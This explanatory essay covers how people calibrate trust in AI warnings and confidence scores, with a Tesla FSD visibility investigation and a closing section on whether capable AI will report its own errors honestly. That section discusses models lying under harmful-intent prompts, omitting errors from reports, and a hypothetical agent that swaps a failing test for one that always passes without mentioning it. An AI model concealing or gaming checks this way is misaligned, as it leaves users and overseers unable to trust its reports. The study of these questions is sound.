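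In principle, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are justified, and reliance on the share of silences that are. In the earlier example of a thousand tasks, the storm raised the share of justified alarms and sharply lowered the share of justified silences, so an ideal user would have become more willing to act on a cue and much less willing to accept an answer without one.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether an automated system's false alarms are worse than its misses. In the version they published in 2007, false alarms lowered both compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting the system when it is silent), but misses lowered only reliance. Too many false alarms may convince people that the whole system is poor, even when it is silent.

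Wickens, Dixon and colleagues made the same comparison in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Participants flew a simulated drone while searching the ground. One group had no automated monitor for the aircraft's systems, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were 60% reliable, with errors that were false alerts for one group and misses for the other. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and report results consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance. Under that model, misses should make pilots watch the gauges themselves, which takes attention away from the ground search, while false alerts should make them slower to react to an alert.

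Lowering the warning threshold as a fail-safe can therefore defeat its purpose, because if users ignore a correct warning after too many false ones, the error does as much harm as if the system had missed it.

### Why silent failures do not correct themselves

These results suggest that people become suspicious of an AI when they see it fail. Users who redo a task after a cue often find out whether the cue was justified, so their compliance can adjust, but users who accept an unflagged answer usually don't find out whether it was correct. In the storm example, a user who judged the detector by its flagged cases would have seen it improve, so their compliance would rise and their reliance on unflagged answers would have no reason to fall.

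The experiments fit this account, although no single one tests it. Participants in the betting game saw every outcome, and five confident errors were enough to make them cautious. Participants in the city experiment saw no outcomes, and over 40 photographs they kept trusting an AI that claimed 80% and achieved 70%. A direct test would use the same overconfident AI throughout and vary only how often people learned the outcome.

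If the account is right, some of the loss of trust that Dhuliawala and colleagues describe is useful. It lowers users' earnings when the AI has recovered, but protects them when it has not. Silent failures remove that protection because users' trust stays the same however many errors accumulate.

### What short experiments leave open

Most of these experiments were short and took place online. The betting game lasted 6.7 minutes on average, the income task about half an hour, and the skin-lesion study 34 minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people use a search engine in bursts, and that the gaps between uses might dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust. Over months, users might also learn an AI's weak spots, stop reading its scores, or lose the skill they would need to take over, which a session of 20 or 30 tasks cannot show.

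Errors were also far more common than in many real systems. The scripted AIs were wrong on 30% to 50% of tasks, so participants saw a dozen or so errors in a sitting. If an AI is wrong once in a hundred tasks, a user who does ten tasks a day will see an error about every ten days. By then the user may have stopped checking, and noticing that the AI's confidence was too high would take far longer than any of these studies lasted.

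Participants also had only a cent or two at stake, which is far less serious than missing a tumour, and in most of the games a wrong acceptance cost about as much as a wrong rejection. Li and colleagues expect people to be more conservative when the stakes are high, which would reduce misuse and increase disuse.

Studies of people at work can address some of this. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an AI aid to decide when to work, and examined how designs that show the aid's uncertainty over time affect trust. Earnings in each time slot vary with supply and demand, which neither the driver nor the aid can observe directly, so the aid has to estimate earnings from indirect evidence such as past data. A driver who generally trusts the aid may still not follow it on an especially uncertain day. Drivers also get less feedback than participants in the betting game did, because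 a driver who turns down a recommended slot never finds out what it would have paid.

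## What makes an error signal useful to the person who decides?

Calibration and AUROC compare an AI's scores with its own results, so a researcher can calculate both without knowing who will use the scores. Whether a score improves a decision also depends on how often the user would be right alone and how much effort it takes them to check.

### Two signals with the same test results

Suppose an AI answers two sets of 100 cases and gets 80 right in each. A user working alone would get 95% right in the first set and 60% in the second, whether or not the AI is right on a given case. In the first set, signal 1 scores every right answer 100% and every wrong one 0%. In the second set, it scores every answer 80%. Signal 2 scores every answer 80% in the first set, then scores right answers 100% and wrong ones 0% in the second.

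Each signal produces 80 scores of 100%, 20 scores of 0% and 100 scores of 80%. Both are perfectly calibrated, with the same AUROC (0.875) and the same risk-coverage curve. The table shows the best result the user and the AI can reach together.

| | First set (user 95% right) | Second set (user 60% right) | Total right | Cases done by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | User does all: 95 | AI does all: 80 | 175 | 100 |
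| Signal 1 | User redoes the 20 errors: 99 | AI does all: 80 | 179 | 20 |
| Signal 2 | User does all: 95 | User redoes the 20 errors: 92 | 187 | 120 |

Signal 1 identifies errors in a set of cases that the user would have done by hand anyway, making only five mistakes. Signal 2 identifies errors that would otherwise have been accepted, because the user was right to prefer the AI on those cases. Signal 1 would be more useful to a user with the opposite strengths.

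The value of the user's time can also reverse the ranking of the two signals. Signal 1 saves 80 cases of manual work, and signal 2 adds 20. The two signals are equally good if doing a case by hand is as bad as losing 0.08 of a right answer, and signal 1 is better if manual work is any worse than that.

Researchers seldom test for these differences. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, reviewed 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, all meant to help users decide when to trust it. They found few studies with human participants. Of the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the methods used, 15 were multiple-choice and none involved a decision with serious consequences. Only two combined a real-world use, realistic inputs and questions that people find hard. One popular benchmark consists of grade-school maths problems, which most users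 could solve without an AI. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, criticise calibration for other reasons, including that the result depends on which questions the test contains.

### How much a signal is worth

In decision theory, the value of a signal is how much it improves the best available decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, illustrate this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, so carrying it is the better choice when the chance of rain is above one in three.

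Suppose it rains on 40% of days, and a person loses 30 points for carrying an umbrella and 100 for getting wet. Without a forecast, the best policy is to carry the umbrella every day. A calibrated forecast that alternates between 35% and 45% doesn't help, because carrying the umbrella is still the best decision every day. One that alternates between 20% and 60% saves an average of 5 points a day, because leaving the umbrella at home on the 20% days reduces the expected loss on those days from 30 points to 20. Similarly, scores that separate answers with an 85% chance of being right from answers with a 95% chance don't help a user who would be right 60% of the time alone, because that user should accept the answer either way.

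Guo, Wu and colleagues define the added value of a signal V for a user who already makes decisions D as

value = R(D and V) − R(D)

where R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has only the information in brackets. To estimate it, they collect cases with the user's decision, the signal and the eventual outcome. They train one model to predict the outcome from the user's decision alone and another to predict it from the decision and the signal. Each model's predictions determine the best action in each case, and the difference in average payoff is the estimate. If the signal only repeats what the user's decisions already reflect, the second model does no better than the first.

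The researchers tested the measure with 421 people who guessed the prices of 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. Each participant worked with one of two AIs, both with an average error of about 14%. One AI used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that participants could make little sense of them. Its estimated added value was about 75% higher than the other AI's.

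Participants' errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with the more valuable AI and almost as much, 6.0 points, with the other. When an explanation highlighted the features that carried the extra information, errors fell by 6.9 and 5.3 points respectively. The researchers built the difference between the AIs into the task as a proof of concept, so the effects may differ in size in real work.

Guo, Wu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of all the value available in the task, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. The decisions people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so people did not use most of the value in the AI's predictions.

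*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides such losses into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from failing to tell when following it is right and when it is wrong. In the two-signal example, the best policy with signal 2 accepts 80 of the AI's 200 answers. A user who accepted 80 answers at random would rely on the AI at the right rate but get only about 157 cases right instead of 187.

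According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a user who optimally combined the AI's information with their own would never do worse than without it. They would gain less if the AI's information overlapped more with theirs, or if they were more expert. So when people do worse with an AI than without one, the cause must be how they use its output.

### Why a calibrated score can mislead a sensible user

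*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that confidence scores themselves can lead users to go wrong even when they reason sensibly, so bad reasoning about probabilities is only one explanation of why people use the scores poorly.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. The doctor forms their own confidence that the patient will benefit, sees the AI's confidence, and then decides. They say a rational doctor who would treat a patient at certain levels of confidence would also treat if either level were higher, and they call such a policy monotone. They prove that in some situations no monotone policy is best, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and patients do benefit more often when the doctor is more confident.

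The following example has 400 patients, with 100 in each cell. The cells show how many would benefit.

| | AI's confidence 40% | AI's confidence 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence 45% | 10 | 80 |
| Doctor's confidence 55% | 70 | 40 |

The AI is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it scored at 40% would benefit, as would 120 of the 200 it scored at 60%. The doctor is calibrated too. The best policy is to treat only the patients in the cells with 80 and 70, which is the right decision for 300 patients. But a doctor with a monotone policy who treats those two cells will also treat the bottom right cell, where the AI and the doctor are both at their higher level of confidence, and will be right for 280. No other monotone policy does better. This pattern could arise if the same misleading test result raised both the doctor's confidence and the AI's.

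The scores in this example lack a property that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human-alignment:

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Here Y = 1 means that the patient benefits, h is the doctor's confidence, and b is the AI's confidence. If both are at least as high for one group of patients as for another, the first group must benefit at least as often. In the table, the share of patients who benefit instead falls from 80% to 40% as the doctor's confidence rises, and from 70% to 40% as the AI's confidence rises.

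If the scores are perfectly aligned, some monotone policy is optimal. If no violation is larger than α, and a right decision scores one point and a wrong one zero, some monotone policy comes within 2.5α of the best. With violations of up to two percentage points, that policy would make at most five fewer right decisions per hundred than the best policy.

A designer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, by calibrating the AI's scores separately within each level of the user's confidence. Among patients the doctor gave a 45% chance of benefit, an AI score of 40% becomes 10% and a score of 60% becomes 80%. Among those the doctor gave a 55% chance, 40% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 40%. Each score now equals the true rate of benefit for that group of patients, so a higher score always means a higher chance of benefit. A doctor who treats whenever the score is above 50% will make the right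 decision for 300 patients. Ordinary recalibration would not have changed the original scores, because they were already calibrated overall.

Users have to state their confidence before they see the AI's, and the designer needs records with known outcomes at every level of user confidence. For a fixed number of score bins, halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of records needed. Multicalibration also leaves a doctor with less to do, because the score already incorporates the doctor's opinion.

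Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence in a public dataset, using answers that 471 people in the US gave before and after AI advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting income. Participants' confidence rose with the AI's at every level of their own initial confidence, as the theory assumes. People with advice did better than the AI alone only in the cities task, which had the best-aligned scores. In the income task, where alignment was worst, the largest violation was about 30 percentage points. The tasks also differ in other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

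### The card game

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) varied alignment within a single task, an online card game played by 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated their confidence that it was red. Then they saw the AI's confidence, could revise their guess, and won or lost a point.

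Three groups played with the same perfectly calibrated AI but saw different selections of cards. The first saw an unbiased selection. The second saw a selection that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure, so if the pile had more red cards than the figure implied, players tended to see even more. The third saw a selection biased the other way, which tended to make players less confident of red when the pile had more red cards than the figure implied. A fourth group saw the same kind of selection as the third, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's figures using rounds played by 302 other people.

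| Cards the players saw | AI's scores | Largest alignment violation |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Original | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI's figure | Original | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the AI's figure | Original | 0.20 |
| Biased towards the AI's figure | Multicalibrated | 0.12 |

When a player's first guess was not the best one, the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often than the third group, by at least 15 percentage points. However, the biased selections changed the quality of the players' own information as well as the alignment. The researchers controlled for whether the first guess was right, but this doesn't fully separate the two effects. The better-aligned AI also misled some players whose first guess had been right.

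Comparing the third and fourth groups is cleaner, because their cards had the same bias and only the AI's scores differed. Multicalibration raised the rate of best final guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence was very strong in rounds where the first guess was already the best one, but weak in the others, where the data favoured an improvement by only 2.6 to 1. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a more thorough adjustment to have a larger effect, but they have not tested this.

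### Learning when to trust the score

Users might instead learn the best policy from experience, even if it isn't monotone. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) studied how alignment affects the speed of this learning. They measured regret, the total payoff a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start.

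Without alignment, a learner has to find out what to do for each combination of their own confidence and the AI's. Four levels of their own and ten of the AI's make 40 combinations. In the worst case, regret over T decisions grows at least in proportion to √(|H| · |B| · T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels.

With perfect alignment, the best policy at each level of the user's confidence is to say yes whenever the AI's confidence is above a certain cut-off. The learner then has to find four cut-offs instead of making 40 decisions. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a method that, at each step, picks the cut-off that would have earned the most in past cases at that level of the user's confidence. Its regret grows no faster than √(|H| · T · log T). This bound no longer depends on the number of AI confidence levels, so an aligned AI could report finer-grained scores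 without making them harder to learn to use.

They then simulated learners on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. The learners that assumed alignment lost less than one that treated every combination separately, even though none of the data were perfectly aligned. The exception was the income task, where the outcome did not become steadily more likely as the AI's confidence rose.

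These learners were algorithms, and people may learn differently. The theory also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

### Exaggerated confidence that improved decisions

Multicalibration adapts the score to the user but keeps it accurate. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) dropped the accuracy requirement. Participants did the same four kinds of task, marking their answer and confidence on a slider, then saw the AI's advice on the same scale and could move their mark. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

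In the first round of data collection, people changed their responses after seeing the advice about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict whether a person would respond and by how much, and then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. If z is the logit of the AI's confidence in its recommended answer, the displayed confidence is

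1 / (1 + exp(−(αz + β)))

where α and β are the fitted numbers, neither of them below zero. With α and β both equal to 1, for example, a true confidence of 60% would appear as 80%, and 90% would appear as 96%. The recommended answer never changes.

The researchers then recruited 50 people in the US for each task and showed each either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. Among people in the UK, it added 8.5 percentage points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities. The improvement was significant when the researchers combined the results from both countries (p = 0.009).

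Exaggerating the AI's confidence probably helped because its advice was much more accurate than the participants' own judgment. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone were right 64% of the time, so participants would have done best to accept it every time, and the exaggeration pushed them towards that. The gains were larger on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. In theory, understating the AI's confidence can also be the best adjustment if users would otherwise rely on the AI too much.

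Exaggerating an AI's confidence can mislead the user. Someone who sees 80% on answers that are right 60% of the time has a false picture of the system, and may rely on that figure for other decisions, such as whether to pay for a second opinion. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use. They aimed to show that designers should model how people respond to advice. They also suggest viewing the exaggeration as a nudge, since people may not fully grasp what a confidence of 0.7 implies, and a higher figure may convey it better.

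The nudge would probably wear off if users learned how often the scores were right. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, and the researchers assumed that participants' behaviour would not change over time. As in the betting game, users who noticed a few confident errors might then trust the AI too little. A trust calibration cue can use the same model of human behaviour and still display the accurate score. The software can predict when a user is about to reject good advice and recommend accepting it.

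### Counting the cost of a check and of an interruption

To decide when a cue is worth showing, the designer has to compare its likely benefit with what it costs the user. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, calculate the payoff of a user who either accepts the AI's answer or does the task by hand. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and doing the task by hand costs λ in time and effort. If the user is right with probability a when working alone, they should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

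a − λ / (1 + β)

With a = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. If the penalty for errors is nine times as large (β = 9), the threshold rises to 0.79. Okamura and Yamada's rule, which compares the AI's reliability directly with the user's, is the special case in which manual work carries no penalty.

The formula leaves out the cost of reading the cue itself, but it is easy to add. Suppose each cue costs the user k in lost attention, and a share s of cues changes the user's choice from accepting the answer to working by hand. The software should then show a cue only when the AI's chance of being right is below

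a − λ / (1 + β) − k / (s(1 + β))

With k = 0.05 and the original values of a, λ and β, the threshold is 0.70 if half the cues change the user's mind and 0.50 if only one in ten does. A system whose users mostly ignore its cues should therefore show them only for the answers most likely to be wrong. Fukuchi and Yamada's Predictive Reliance Calibrator estimates something close to s by predicting a worker's choice with and without the cue.

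Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers to maximise the expected payoff of the user and the AI together, assuming a user who is always right (a = 1) and costs of λ = 0.5 and β = 1. They tried two types of model on four real datasets, covering credit (two sets), reoffending and hospital deaths. Expected payoff usually rose, but the payoff from actual decisions fell for both types of model on all four datasets. The two measures can diverge because the expected payoff of an accepted answer rises with the model's confidence in the correct option, even if the answer is wrong.

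On one credit dataset and the reoffending data, the payoff after training was 0.50, which is what a perfect user would earn by doing every case by hand. The training had apparently produced models that were never confident enough for the user to accept their answers. On the credit data, the user therefore lost advice that had brought the payoff to about 0.575.

Each way of judging a signal requires different information about the user.

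| Method | What the designer has to know about the user |
|---|---|
| Calibration and AUROC | Nothing |
| Bansal and colleagues' threshold | Accuracy when working alone, cost of manual work and cost of an error |
| Guo, Wu and colleagues' added value | Decisions made without the signal on cases with known outcomes, and the payoffs |
| Human-alignment | Confidence stated before seeing the AI's, on cases with known outcomes |
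| Vodrahalli and colleagues' adjustment | How people change their answers in response to advice |

A user's average accuracy can be too crude a basis for advising them when to accept the AI's answers. Bansal and colleagues assume the user is equally accurate on every case, but the user in the two-signal example is right 95% of the time on one set and 60% on the other, or 77.5% overall. A system that knew only this average would advise accepting every answer with a score of 80%, because 80% is higher than the average. With signal 1, the total would still be 179. With signal 2, it would fall from 187 to 172, because the user would accept the AI's answers in the set where they do better alone. Signal 2, which has the higher potential value, would then be worse than no signal for a user who knew their own strengths.

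Payoffs are often hard to specify, so Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest comparing signals under all proper scoring rules, a large family of payoff functions that reward people for reporting their probabilities honestly. If one signal is at least as valuable as another under all of these rules, the designer can choose it without specifying exact payoffs.

Ordinary records may already contain some of the information about users. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo, Wu and colleagues used radiologists' written reports as the users' decisions and blood test results as the outcome. All five image models they tested added information to the reports, and the reports added information to every model.

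## What happened when a driving system had to notice that it could not see?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance feature that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible for the car. It uses only cameras to monitor the road, so it must detect when glare, fog or dust obscures their view and warn the driver in time. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether it does this since October 2024. The case is a test of warnings that depend on an AI's self-assessment when it is used on public roads, where nobody sets its reliability in advance.

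### A detector for poor visibility

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar, but in mid-2021 the company began to rely on cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation, Tesla also developed a degradation detection system, which it sent to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver.

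The alert is a trust calibration cue that depends on a self-estimate, which the software presumably makes from the same images it uses to drive. It can still be possible to detect sun glare this way, since an image can be recognisably washed out even if nobody can tell what is behind the glare. Thin dust may be harder to detect, because a road with a hidden car on it can look like an empty road. Poor visibility, like an unfamiliar input, is also only an imperfect sign of error, since the car may drive correctly through haze.

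### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 because of four crash reports. In the most serious crash, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes in reduced visibility, involving one death and one injury. On 18 March it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and raised the estimated number of vehicles covered from 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

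In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the system either did not detect the impairment or alerted the driver too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and the warning failed together, so drivers who relied on the absence of an alert had no reason to take over.

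Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis is that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. In the summary that opened the engineering analysis, published under the same title, NHTSA raises concerns about the detector both as first deployed and as later updated. At that point the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

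The crashes are not enough to work out how often the detector fails, because there is usually no crash to report when it alerts a driver in time and the driver takes over. Nine missed warnings could mean that the detector caught 99% of 900 dangerous losses of visibility, or half of 18. The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period.

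NHTSA has not found that the cars have a defect. It says the data "raise concerns". In a later letter to Tesla, it defines the "alleged defect" as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Its statements about late or missing alerts are firmer, but they apply only to the crashes it reviewed.

### The seconds before an alert

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One of them divides a warning into steps and asks how long each takes:

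- from the moment the obscured view appears until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
- from first detection until the driver receives an alert;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when glare hides a stopped vehicle 240 metres ahead. The system shows an alert one second after it recognises the glare. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared and stops in another 64 metres.

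| | System recognises glare after 3 seconds | System recognises glare after 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left when the alert appears | 120 m | 90 m |
| Distance left when the driver brakes | 75 m | 45 m |
| Result | Stops with 11 m to spare | Hits the vehicle at 59 km/h |

A test that only checked whether an alert appeared would count both cases as successes. Measures such as AUROC also ignore timing unless the researchers set a deadline for the score. For a moving car, a correct warning after the deadline is about as useful as no warning.

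NHTSA also asks which conditions the system recognises but keeps driving in, which ones make it hand over control, and which ones it cannot recognise. Tesla can't answer the last question from the detector's output, because a condition the detector misses leaves no alert in the log. Tesla would need crash reports, tests in known fog or glare, or recordings labelled by people.

### When the software had already registered the pedestrian

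An earlier fatal crash shows how a warning can fail even after the sensors detect a hazard. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the car's radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

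The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it discarded the history it would have used to predict her path. According to the board's preliminary report from May 2018, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert them when emergency braking was needed.

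According to the final report, from November 2019, the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. A sound alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. To stop from the car's speed of about 43 mph, with the reaction time and braking assumed above, the operator would have needed an alert about three seconds before impact.

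In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its label for what was in front of it, a sign that it had not reliably identified the object, seconds before it recognised the danger. No cue alerted the operator to this. Such a warning might not have been practical, since an alert for every object with an unstable label could have sounded constantly. In the Tesla crashes, NHTSA's concern begins a step earlier, with the software's failure to detect that its cameras were impaired. Faster alerts would have helped the Uber operator, but they do not help a Tesla driver if the software never detects the glare.

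### The threshold, the colour and the chime

Several of NHTSA's requests concern how Tesla chose when and how to warn.

| Request | What NHTSA asks for | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Delays between obscured view, recognition, alert and disengagement, and conditions the system can't recognise | 12 August 2026 |
| 13 | The conditions and the confidence threshold that trigger each alert, and whether drivers can turn it off | 23 September 2026 |
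| 14 | Reasons for each change to the alerts, including any safety tests | 12 August 2026 |
| 15 | Training data, thresholds, and counts of correct and incorrect detections for two versions of the detector | 12 August 2026 |
| 16 | Changes that reduced false detections, and any effect on missed ones | 23 September 2026 |

Request 16 covers changes since April 2023 aimed at false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking or slowing that came with them. Drivers dislike needless braking, and it can be dangerous, but raising the detection threshold to prevent it also makes the detector miss more cases of poor visibility. For a detector with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would lower the hit rate from 64% to 37%. A better detector could reduce both kinds of error, so the counts of false and missed detections both matter. If false detections fell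 and missed ones rose, Tesla may only have raised the threshold.

The counts also have to come from the right conditions. NHTSA asks how many examples in the training and test data show fog, glare or airborne dust, the conditions linked to the known crashes. If most of its test images showed clear roads, a detector could have an excellent overall record and still miss most cases of dust.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated the degradation that glare causes in its cameras' images. If it works, drivers will need fewer alerts, but a threshold chosen for the old images may no longer suit the new ones. NHTSA asks whether Tesla changed the thresholds as a result.

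Request 14 asks Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA treats the change as established. The letter does not say whether the change was part of the detector update that Tesla began that June, or whether any of the nine crashes involved the revised alert.

A driver looking at the road can hear a chime but may miss a yellow message on the screen. Still, the falling tone in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment did little better than the warning sign. The quieter alert may also make sense if most of the red alerts were false, since drivers could have learned to ignore them and a milder signal might better suit an uncertain estimate. Whether that applies here depends on how many of the alerts were justified, a figure NHTSA has requested.

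What drivers had heard about the system may also have affected how they interpreted a lack of alerts. In its letter, NHTSA lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed this would be less likely to question why there was no alert in fog.

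### An open case

An engineering analysis is the last investigative step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). A March Bloomberg report in Transport Topics also describes the upgrade as a possible basis for a recall, and says Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were originally due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). One of the eight asks for material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. The document's contents are not public, so little can be concluded from its title.

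The answers may not become public either. An earlier response from Tesla was confidential in its entirety, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). So outside researchers may never see the hit rates and false alarm rates that would show how well the detector works.

In October 2026, Digital Trends (2026) still described the visibility investigation in the present tense, and its timeline showed no recall or closure after the March upgrade. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of users on 21 November 2026 and claimed "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and better control of speed in bad weather. These claims are about how well the car drives, and better driving would not by itself improve the car's ability to recognise when it can't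 see. If NHTSA finds that the older detector was inadequate, it will still have to establish whether the version then on the road is any better.

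## Will a more capable AI report its own unreliability honestly?

Tesla's software cannot warn a driver about glare it has not detected. An AI that carries out long tasks can fail its user in another way, by having information that something went wrong and leaving it out of its report. More capable models will probably have more information about their own errors, but it is much less clear that they will report more of it.

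### Ignorance and concealment

Ignorance means the system has no information that its output is wrong. Concealment means it has that information but omits or contradicts it in its report, whether or not anything like an intention is involved. Both look the same to the user, who sees a confident answer and no cue.

Researchers can sometimes tell a model's lies from gaps in its knowledge by asking the same question in more than one way to find out what the model believes. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite*, count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. They collected multiple-choice questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly after a neutral prompt but incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user wanted to cause harm. Claude often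 refuses such questions, so the researchers forced it to pick an option. Missing knowledge can't explain the wrong answers, since Claude answered the same questions correctly after the neutral prompt.

The number of warnings a user gets depends on how many of its errors the AI has information about and what share of those it reports. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, has information about 60 of them and reports 90% of those. The user gets 54 warnings. A more capable version might have information about 90 of its errors but report only half of them, so the user gets 45. Better methods of estimating reliability would not solve this, because at a 50% reporting rate at least half the errors go unreported, however good the estimates are.

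In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty separately from accuracy, larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones. Tests of false statements also miss omissions. Researchers writing for Anthropic point out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, an agent could skip two checks and describe only the ones it ran.

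### When the report is all the user has

The longer a task is, the more the user depends on the AI's own report of its work. A worker who doubts an AI's reading of a CAPTCHA can retype it in seconds, but someone who gives an agent a week's worth of programming can't redo the work, and checking it may take days. Suppose the agent takes 500 steps and in one of them replaces a failing test with one that always passes. A user who reads 25 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the change. If the agent's report mentions it, the user can go straight to it.

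Concealment is also harder to measure than ignorance. If an AI doesn't know about some of its errors, people can check a random sample of its work and apply the error rate to the rest, as long as conditions stay the same. If it reports errors more candidly when the prompt or the surroundings suggest that somebody will check, the sample makes it look more honest than it is.

### How tests reward a guess

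The way developers test language models may make them less likely to answer "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces confident false answers to two stages of training. A model first learns from a large body of text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors come from ignorance, and the model would make them even if the text were error-free. Later training then determines whether the model gives a date anyway or says "I don't know".

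Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best guess has a probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess even when p is tiny. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then earns

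p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For example, two models might know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. One always guesses and gets 73 right and 27 wrong. The other says "I don't know" 30 times.

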